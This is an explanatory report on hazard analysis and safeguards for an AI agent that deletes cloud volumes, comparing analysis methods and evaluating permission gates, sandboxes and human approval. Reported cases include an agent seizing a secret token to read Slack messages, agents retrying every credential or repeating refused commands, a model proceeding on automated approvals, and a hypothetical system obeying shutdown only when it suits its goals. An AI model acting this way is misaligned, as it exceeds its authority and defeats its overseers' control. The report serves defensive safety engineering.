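Researchers have applied STPA to language models since at least January 2024, when *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) proposed it for a system that answers questions about long military planning orders. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extended it to the most capable AI systems and included language-model agents among the possible controllers.

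*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) studies the case closest to the storage agent. It applies three methods to a coding agent used internally at a generic AI company, which the researchers constructed from what developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

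The first, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), treats published policies as a description of how control should work and looks for gaps. Four control actions had no named person or team responsible for them, including pausing or restricting the model. The sources named an official who could authorise deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to cut deployment back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record, and that companies may have filled them internally.

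Their STPA found the same late halt as in the storage example. The company's safety team orders an agent shut down after it has produced harmful output. The warning may reach the team late, or the team may know what to do but have to wait for its own decision procedure. Published figures give some support for this delay. OpenAI reported a gap of about 30 minutes before human review, and both companies describe monitoring that runs after a session has ended. A warning about code may therefore arrive after the company has merged it.

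The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variation in how people work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how several safeguards could weaken together over months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The code grows but the number of reviewers does not. Each change is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce control. A new model can also weaken safeguards suddenly if the monitoring was tuned to the old one.

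If a year without trouble led the company to relax three barriers in the storage agent's fault tree, doubling the failure probability of each (the credential, the gate and the backups), expected losses would rise eightfold. The average interval between losses would fall from 118 years to about 15, even though each change looked small on its own.

Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any of this. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but the team had only documents about how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which may not hold for a model that evades monitoring. Their results are most useful as a list of things to measure, such as the number and age of permission exceptions or the time from alert to intervention.

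### A classification of causes

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) sorts the causes of loss of control by where they arise in the control loop. The categories are how the controller chooses commands, its process model, the controlled process, the actuators that carry out commands, the sensors that return feedback, and delays. An analyst can use the listed causes as prompts during the fourth step of STPA.

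One entry concerns a shutdown command to an AI system whose goals differ from those its designers intended. The system obeys only when doing so suits its own goals, and the controller's process model is wrong because it is based on the intended ones. Another entry concerns safety limits that nobody has set, perhaps because AI develops faster than regulation. The paper presents the same material in two tables. One goes from effects to causes, for people responsible for a particular system, and the other goes from causes to effects, for people such as regulators who want to remove a cause wherever it occurs.

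Barrett and colleagues cover only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system. They leave out AI systems that act as controllers, groups of interacting agents and malicious people. The storage agent is a controlled process when the engineer halts it, but a controller when it deletes a volume. The classification therefore helps with the "halt" row of the table and much less with the "delete volume" row, which accounts for most of the storage company's risk.

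### Objections to the method

The usual complaint about STPA is that it takes too much work. Even *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which builds on the method and examines using language models to carry it out, calls this kind of analysis labour-intensive. The three commands in the example give 12 cells, and four classes of explanation for each cell make 48 questions. An agent with 200 tools would require 3,200 questions, and more if some cells hold several entries.

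Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has required far fewer resources than older methods, and that a team can begin with a few broad commands and add detail only where it matters. They developed the method, so they are not neutral judges of the resources it requires. Thomas is more cautious about his four classes. He says they take longer to teach and that their effect on working time is unclear, though in one real project experts answered a question from the first class in under 15 minutes. The work is clearly manageable for an agent with four tools but may not be for a general-purpose agent, which is one more reason to prefer narrow agents, as Doshi and colleagues do.

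Critics can also object that the result depends on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures from the same sources, but say the benefit of the method is that others can inspect each judgement. Thomas claims that his formal classes make results more consistent between analysts. However, the evidence he lists is a series of projects in which the classes revealed scenarios that earlier work had missed. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't show that two separate teams would agree, which is what the hospital studies of FMEA tested.

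The method deliberately omits probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as metal parts do, and that engineers on real projects often dismiss a hazard as extremely unlikely when it has a plausible cause. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected cells to vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings, because estimates made from public documents would look more precise than they are.

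These are strong reasons to distrust invented numbers, but they do not rule out measurement. The storage company has a limited budget and must decide which scenario to address first. It can use STPA to find the scenarios and then look for relevant events to count. For *staging-bookings*, it could count how often in the past year a team put a test volume into live use without renaming it.

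## Choosing methods and estimating what the list missed

The storage company could analyse its agent with FMEA, a fault tree and STPA in turn, but few organisations do that much. Of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two. One reason is the time these analyses take. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Dean Franklin and colleagues that an average FMEA in health care takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. In a six-month trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff who treat children and adolescents in hospital proposed 19 topics and completed eight. They dropped seven of the others for lack of time.

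A company that pays for only one analysis should know how much that analysis is likely to miss. The best evidence comes from trials in which two teams or two methods examined the same system.

### Two teams with one method

The two hospital teams whose ratings disagreed so widely also wrote different lists. Each listed about 50 ways the antibiotic treatment could fail, but only 17, about a third of either list, appeared on both. According to Westgard's summary, the teams also named 21 and 32 causes, with 10 in common, and made 26 and 39 recommendations, with 9 in common.

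The two teams differed over what could go wrong at each step, and ignorance of the process is unlikely to explain this. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, and Shebl and colleagues report that both teams had described the main steps correctly.

Nine of the 22 reported incidents that Shebl and colleagues used to check the ratings were of types that neither team had listed: seven omitted doses and two prescriptions that specified the wrong way of giving the drug. It is surprising that both teams missed omitted doses, because these were the most commonly reported failure and teams using FMEA are supposed to ask whether each function might not happen at all.

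A senior doctor who reviewed the lists found further gaps, such as a failure to check for allergies. There may be others, since only three of the 56 professionals the researchers approached sent comments.

### Two methods on one system

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a health-care version of FMEA with the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went wrong. Two groups, one for each method, analysed a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

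The FMEA group found 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT group found 61 in two. The SWIFT group was faster partly because it did not have to analyse causes. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks fully matched risks on the FMEA list, and another 11 partially matched. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it chose to pursue. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match. Even so, nine of the ten participants believed their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards, so a team's confidence is poor evidence that its list is complete.

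In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Thirteen FMEA hazards matched 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. STPA also gave more detailed causes, particularly for lost or delayed signals, while FMEA gave ratings that a team could use to set priorities.

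The totals are almost equal, but the hazards that only one method found differ in a way that matters for unintended execution. Only STPA found the three hazards in which a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily, while only FMEA identified the risks of a failed switch between automatic and manual braking and of an attacker imitating a measuring device.

A different person carried out each analysis, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five in research. Potts and colleagues' trial has a milder form of the same problem, since different people took part in each workshop.

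The *STPA Primer*, a guide to the method, claims that STPA identifies all the causes that other techniques identify, and more. But in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, FMEA identified eight hazards that STPA did not, which is a reason not to rely on that claim. A more skilled analyst may have found those hazards with STPA, but a company's results depend on the skill of its own analysts.

The Electric Power Research Institute, an American energy research organisation, compared methods for analysing the digital controls of nuclear power plants by whether each could identify failures of control, trace their consequences and help to rank the risks, rather than by a count of hazards. It concluded that no single method was adequate as it stood and suggested combining two established ones. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees. The pairing also suits the storage agent, because STPA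 can reveal that a misleading volume name leads to a deletion, and a fault tree can then show which barriers would have to fail for the data to be lost.

### Estimating how many routes are missing

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries the mark.

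Suppose one team lists 40 routes to an unwanted deletion, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The team with 50 routes found 20 of the other team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the routes that exist, there must be 100:

40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 routes, so about 30 are missing. Potts and colleagues used a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples. For lists of length *a* and *b* with *m* routes in common, it is:

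(a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 99 for the same example. The table shows capture-recapture estimates for the three trials. The estimate of 190 comes from Potts and colleagues, and the other two use the simpler formula. For the car system, two pairs of FMEA hazards count as one hazard each, to match the broader STPA entries.

| Trial | Length of each list | In common | Found in total | Estimated total | Share found |
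|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues: two teams, FMEA | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 56% |
| Potts and colleagues: SWIFT and FMEA | 61 and 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 | 58% |
| Sulaman and colleagues: FMEA and STPA | 19 and 22 | 11 | 30 | 38 | 79% |

By this estimate, a single hospital team found only about a third of the possible failures. The figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half. Ignoring partial matches would have raised the estimate to about 260, and counting them in full would have lowered it to about 150. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately on which risks matched (Cohen's kappa of 0.48).

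Another estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses incident records. Suppose the storage company has 60 recorded incidents and near misses, and 12 of them each took a route that appears only once in the records. If each of the 60 is left out in turn, the remaining 59 lack its route in 12 cases. So if the next incident comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, the chance that it will take a route the company has never recorded is about 12 in 60, or 20 percent. With so few incidents, the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

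Capture-recapture estimates how many routes are missing, while Good-Turing estimates how often they will cause an incident. Thirty missing routes might account for half of next year's incidents or almost none, so the company should calculate both estimates if it has the data.

A team can also test its list directly against incidents, as Shebl and colleagues did. Nine of their 22 incidents, or 41 percent, were of types that neither team had listed. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

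### Why the estimates are usually too low

Capture-recapture assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Suppose 100 routes exist. Fifty are obvious, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each one. The other 50 are obscure, and each team has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. On average, each team lists 45 routes and the lists share 32.5, so the formula estimates a total of about 62. Together the teams have found 57 or 58 routes, so they will think they have nearly finished, although more than 40 are still missing.

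The estimate is less accurate when there are routes to failure that neither team can find. In the warfarin trial, both groups worked from a diagram that covered only tasks under the service's direct control. Earlier interviews and incident investigations had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services. Neither list mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. The estimate of 190 risks does not account for hazards outside the shared diagram.

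The storage company would repeat this mistake if it gave two teams the same diagram of the agent's action path. An old cleanup script that deletes volumes without involving the agent does not appear on that diagram, so both teams would probably miss it. Their lists might overlap almost perfectly, and the company would wrongly take the overlap as evidence that the lists were complete.

The formula can also give too high a total. This happens when two teams divide the system between them, or when two methods look for different kinds of failure, because their findings will overlap little. A team that treats "wrong volume deleted" and "live volume removed" as different routes will also overestimate what is missing.

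Good-Turing has a similar weakness, because it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. Suppose the storage company gives its agent a fifth tool, which resizes volumes, and 30 percent of the next incidents involve it. At first, all of those incidents will take new routes. If the old 20 percent estimate still holds for the other incidents, the chance that the next incident takes an unseen route is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 percent. A new model could have the same effect without any visible change to the tools. The estimate also omits any route whose incidents nobody notices or reports.

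Neither calculation accounts for severity. A list that covers 95 percent of incidents may still omit the one that destroys the company's main database.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a list in minutes, so a second analysis seems to take little extra work. The time saved could be especially large for STPA, where each extra command adds many questions.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure and the losses and hazards that people had identified, and had it write unsafe control actions and scenarios 50 at a time. An engineer then rejected any that did not apply to the system or that the model had invented. The paper reports high accuracy, whereas two earlier studies it cites found that about half or fewer of the outputs were correct.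 The 2025 test used a case from the published *STPA Handbook*, which the model may have seen in training, so the result might not carry over to a private system.

Accuracy in this sense also doesn't measure coverage, since a model that listed ten obvious items would get a perfect score even if it missed a hundred others. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial with ChatGPT that found signs of a trade-off between the two. Prompts designed for STPA produced more relevant but less comprehensive results. The trial compared ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand with published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but repeated exchanges between the model and experts could produce better results than the experts' own analysis. Current models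 are much more capable, so the finding about unsupervised use may be out of date.

Qi and colleagues' explanation for the benefit is still useful. A model may suggest widely documented risks that an analyst has forgotten, while the analyst knows things about her system that nobody has published. For the storage agent, a model might well suggest that deleting a volume could destroy its backups, since public accounts of the PocketOS incident describe this. It could not identify a forgotten script on one of the company's servers unless somebody gave it that information.

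Experience is also limited when the technology is new. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that identifying failure modes becomes speculative for systems without a failure history. This limits both human analysts and language models when they assess AI agents.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines a tool in which ordinary software handles part of STPA. The software creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must fill in each entry or give a reason why it doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a combination, but it could still miss contexts in which a command would do harm.

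The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five vendors. The lists were hard to compare. An early version matched entries by their identifiers, so it found no matches when models used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared wording, but comparing meanings gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher. A gap that large would make a capture-recapture estimate almost meaningless. Suppose two models each list 100 unsafe control actions. If 20 match by wording, the estimated total is 500, but if 70 match by meaning, it is 143. Even the larger overlap might only show that the models learned from similar text.

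Scores from a language model can also be inconsistent. When the researchers had a model judge the tool's output, the model's agreement with their fixed text-matching program was only 0.39 on Cohen's kappa. In an early experiment, stronger instructions seemed to increase the tool's coverage of its own hazards to the maximum, but this result disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings.

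The paper's main proposal is to run STPA on the analysing tool itself. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer who can override those checks. The analysis found several ways in which the tool could mislead its users:

- The model cites a safety standard that does not exist.
- Nobody records which version of the model produced a result.
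- The tool emails a report that still contains known errors.
- Somebody tampers with the system description to steer the analysis.

The researchers turned such hazards into 29 rules, 21 for the content of an analysis and eight for the process around it. They had the tool analyse its own design and checked how many of the rules its output reflected. With a strong pair of models, the output reflected 18 content rules and all eight process rules. With a weaker pair, it reflected 12 content rules and three process rules. In a separate test with 20 adversarial prompts, adding the content rules to the model's instructions raised its average safety score by 79 percent, whereas general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had no effect.

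These results support using careful instructions and a strong model, but they don't show how many hazards the tool would miss in another system. The program that counted recovered rules looked for particular wording, so an analysis could score well by mentioning a subject without examining it properly. The hazard of a tampered description does apply directly to the storage company. If its engineers paste real logs into the analysing model's input, an instruction planted in a log could make the model leave out a route.

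### Which method to use, and when to stop

For an agent with few tools, the company should start with STPA and examine the commands that could cause permanent harm. For the storage agent, this means starting with *delete volume*. STPA suits agents because they can do great damage while every part works as designed, and Sulaman and colleagues' trial gives some evidence that it is better at finding unwanted actions. FMEA is a better first choice for the harness and the backup system, which are ordinary software with known ways of failing. A fault tree is most useful once the company has a list of routes to the harm and needs to know which failures would have to coincide.

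A second analysis is worth doing if a wrong action could not be undone, if an incident happens in a way the first list did not include, or if the agent gets a new tool. Different people should do it, using a diagram they draw themselves and preferably another method. They should finish their list before they see the first one, because otherwise the overlap between the two lists cannot be used to estimate what both missed. A language model should suggest failures only after the people have written their own lists, and an engineer should check each suggestion against the real system.

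The company can stop when a new analysis adds no serious route that needs another barrier, and when recent incidents and near misses all fit routes already on the list. Even if 20 incidents in a row fit the list, the chance that the next one will not could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 incidents in a row that all fit. Few companies will have that many for one agent, so most will have to stop earlier and spend the next 96 hours on barriers that also work against routes they have not found.

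## Choosing barriers for each route

Once the storage company has its list of routes, it has to decide what to put in their way. It should consider the possible barriers in this order:

1. Remove the agent's ability to take the action.
2. Limit the action with a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces.
3. Have a model check each proposed action.
4. Ask a person.
5. Make the action reversible.

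The barriers are ordered by how much has to go right when the agent acts, starting with the least. An agent without permission to delete a volume cannot delete it, whatever it has read or concluded. A fixed rule works if somebody wrote the right condition beforehand. A model has to judge each request correctly, a person has to be paying attention, and a reversible deletion helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. Barriers near the top usually block more useful work, because removing an ability also prevents the work that depended on it, while a delay before deletion only requires some extra storage. The company should therefore start at the top and move down when a barrier would block too much wanted work.

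A barrier low on the list can still be the most valuable one in a particular system, as a delay would have been at PocketOS. Most systems need a way to reverse mistakes as well as the earlier barriers.

### Removing the ability

Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. The storage agent can find unused volumes without being able to delete any. It could list them for a separate program to delete, or the company could give it a credential that works only on volumes an engineer has labelled "disposable".

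Such a credential closes the "excess credential" route. It also limits the harm from misread instructions, wrong targets and planted text, because the provider refuses any resulting command for an unlabelled volume. The drawback is that unused volumes stay in the account until somebody labels them. The barrier fails if the agent finds a second credential or if the label is wrong, which could easily have happened with *staging-bookings*.

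That last danger remains in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used the token to read Slack messages.

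A *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, can keep stray credentials out of reach. The storage agent's sandbox could contain one credential and allow connections only to the cloud provider. This would also stop the agent from sending data elsewhere, but it could still delete the wrong volume through the connection it needs.

Sandboxes are harder to use when an agent does varied work. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a container confines useful effects along with destructive ones, and that users soon disable blanket restrictions that get in their way. In one example, an agent copies a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and later publishes the project. Each step is reasonable by itself. A sandbox without network access would prevent the leak, but it would also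 block every legitimate publication.

Adam and colleagues propose instead giving each tool only the permissions that the current request needs. Their system analyses a tool's code to find what the tool can affect, then checks that the developer has put a small, adjustable sandbox around each effect. They tried a prototype on one real tool server. The storage company has only four tools, so it can do much of this by hand, for example by making the credential for *read logs* read-only.

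### Fixed rules outside the model

A rule-based gate is ordinary software that checks each request against written conditions. It differs from a rule in the agent's instructions, which the agent may misread, lose or ignore.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested both kinds of rule on coding agents. With a neutral instructions file and no gate, agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With a gate, no agent crossed in 90 steps, and the gate refused requests in five of those steps. The same agent made all the refused requests, and in one case it was refused seven times and tried every credential it had. Most of the agents would have stayed within the boundary without the gate, but the company cannot know in advance which agent will keep trying to cross it.

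For the storage agent, useful rules include:

- The volume must not be attached to a running service.
- The request must contain a complete identifier that matches exactly one volume.
- Each approval must name one volume, work once and expire after a day.

The first rule would have saved *staging-bookings*. The second stops shortened identifiers, and the third stops repeated calls and stale approvals. The rules would occasionally block a deletion that someone wanted. For example, an engineer would have to detach a volume from an abandoned service before deleting it.

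Rules work less well when they have to detect danger in free text. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a gate with 174 text patterns on 560 actions that it should have blocked. It missed 13.4 percent overall, but 52.9 percent of those in a collection from fields the rules did not target. The overall figure understates the problem because developers had used some of the other actions to improve the rules. A shell command can express the same deletion in many ways, whereas the storage agent's delete tool takes one identifier. A narrow tool therefore makes a rule-based gate much more dependable, because the rule can check facts about the volume instead of inferring a command's effect from its text.

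### Checking each action with a model

A model-based gate uses a language model to allow or block each proposed action. It can handle requests that the rule writers didn't anticipate, and it is meant especially to catch misread instructions and agents that exceed their authority. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a gate, and the gate's performance is unusually well documented.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the gate with manual review. Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this rate alone does not prove that people approve carelessly. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent).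 The classifier, the model that checks commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so an engineer protecting her own data might do better. Anthropic also found a difference in real use: among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

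Anthropic's earlier figures, from March 2026, show the gate's trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. The gate blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The fast first filter alone missed 6.6 percent. The full gate missed more because the slower second check, which clears most of the false alarms, also clears some dangerous actions.

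An independent test found a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, the extent of the change or its risk unclear. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the gate missed 81.0 percent of those it should have blocked.

| Test of the gate | Material | Unwanted actions missed |
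|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions on ambiguous requests, including acceptable ones | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | The 160 of those actions that the classifier examined | 70.3% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

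Gaps in coverage explain a small part of the difference. To save time, the system lets some kinds of action through without running the classifier, and these made up 36.8 percent of the actions in the independent test. But the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the unwanted actions it checked.

The remaining difference probably comes mainly from the requests. People had already recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as a problem, because an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues chose requests that leave unclear what the user has authorised, and Anthropic also found the classifier weakest on such requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite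 the change's history. Ji and colleagues therefore say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's. The August test was easier still because the commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic had kept working on the classifier.

The storage company should use the rate from the test that most resembles its own requests. "Delete volume X" resembles the clear cases, while "remove the old test volumes" resembles the ambiguous ones. Of the ten unwanted requests expected each year, the gate would miss about two at a 17 percent miss rate and about eight at 81 percent. False alarms would also increase, because the classifier wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of acceptable actions in the independent test. If each of the 10,000 tasks led to one deletion request, the gate would raise about 3,200 false alarms a year, compared with 40 at the 0.4 percent rate. Requiring engineers to name the volumes they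 want deleted could therefore improve the gate more than replacing its model.

A gate's effectiveness also depends on the information it receives. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned, so neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a file can influence it directly. But if the user never named a target, the classifier cannot distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it invented. A similar gate for the storage agent would receive "remove unused volumes" and an identifier, but no information about whether the volume was in use.

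In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such facts help. They gave a coding agent 682 tasks that would cause harm if done carelessly. Without a gate, 19.7 percent of the tasks ended in harm. With each of five gates that judged only text, including auto mode, between 14.8 and 18.8 percent did. With the researchers' own gate, Caper, 6.7 percent did. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of what changed, and makes the changes permanent if the model approves.

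In a second set of tasks, each of 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command but different code behind the command. The approving model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins when it had only the conversation, but 1.0 percent with the report of effects. A typical approval took about three seconds.

Even this gate reduced the share of the 682 tasks completed safely from 57.4 to 48.6 percent. The choice of agent made a larger difference than any gate. When the agent used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with no gate, 52.7 percent of tasks ended in harm.

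Caper cannot rehearse the storage agent's deletions because they happen on the provider's systems and a local copy cannot undo them. The company can still have its gate query the provider for which service uses the volume and when a program last wrote to it. Anthropic has added a similar step to auto mode, which now gives the classifier the state of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

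A blocked agent may also try again. In OpenAI's tests, after an automatic reviewer refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The storage agent runs without anyone watching, so its harness should end the task after repeated refusals rather than wait for approval.

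### Whether gates fail together

A second gate is useful only if it catches what the first one misses. Yang measured this on the same 560 actions. Two model judges each missed 10.5 percent, and together they missed 5.2 percent, almost five times the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. The rule-based gate and one of these judges together missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence.

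The rules were less accurate than the judge but contributed more because they failed on different actions. Improving the rules did not necessarily improve the combination. An extra set of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule-based gate's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' tendency to fail together arose because some actions are hard for any judge, with estimates ranging from 32 to 62 percent depending on the method. The test also did not include an attacker who adapted to the gates, and such an attacker could look for actions that pass both.

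Those test actions did not come from an agent that the gates were checking, so the results do not show whether a gate makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed in 90.0 percent of the missions in which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the dependence between their failures, but using one from a different vendor did not significantly reduce it further. The second agent was continuing the work, not approving it, so the 90 percent figure is not a miss rate for a gate, but it is a good reason to avoid using an agent's own model to check it.

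Asking the agent to review its own action in the same conversation is probably worse. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer when they believe they took it than when they see the same action without that attribution. The effect is strongest for actions a model has just generated.

If a tester measures the classifier's miss rate on unwanted actions that the agent itself proposed, the rate includes any errors the agent and classifier share. Anthropic's 17 percent rate was measured this way, while its 5.7 percent rate comes from synthetic actions. Shared errors may explain part of the gap, although the two sets also contained different kinds of action. The company needs a rate measured on the agent's own unwanted actions for the fault tree, because dependent barriers can multiply the expected losses.

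Different models do not always fail together. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a system in which voting corrected 36 of 37 failures by a single model. The remaining error occurred when a service outage left only two models to vote. If failures had been independent, two models should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. The models had different weaknesses. One tended to return nothing, and another tended to leave out a single item.

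Different models can make the same mistake if they receive the same wrong information. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore varies the checking model and the data source separately. In the *staging-bookings* example, a second model given only the misleading name and ambiguous logs would probably have approved the deletion too.

### Asking a person

A person can know things that no gate has access to, such as a plan to reuse a volume next week. But people who receive too many approval requests stop examining them, which is called *approval fatigue*. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

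Many users also turn off some prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Almost all of these rules were broad enough to permit practically any command, so prompts gave little protection to the users who wrote them.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge, though users may also reject them just because they want a different approach. Instead of making 40 separate requests a day, the storage agent could present one weekly list of volumes, with the provider's own record of who uses each.

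Adding an ordinary approver behind a good classifier may achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Human review should be saved for decisions where people have information the automated check lacks, such as the few deletions that involve production volumes. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

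Some agents decide for themselves when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when to pause and ask, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
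|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy helped the older model far more. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it made fewer errors for the policy to prevent. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not predict error rates in ordinary use. The tests also don't show how well real users would answer the agent's questions.

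A confirmation policy fails if the agent does not wait for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra often asked for permission (81 percent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of those cases, Astra had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. The collected incidents contained no example of the "invented approval" route. This behavior is the closest published match, though it occurred in a simulation.

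Old permissions can carry over in the same way. OpenAI gave an always-on version of Astra a series of tasks whose limits changed, often without an explicit announcement. It committed moderate violations of those limits in 8.6 percent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. For the storage agent, software outside the model should therefore record each approval and check that it is still valid.

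### Making the action reversible

Delayed deletion and separate backups work no matter what caused the deletion, even if it was an old script that never passes through the agent's gate. However, the company pays for storage it may not need, and restoring a backup loses any data written since the last copy.

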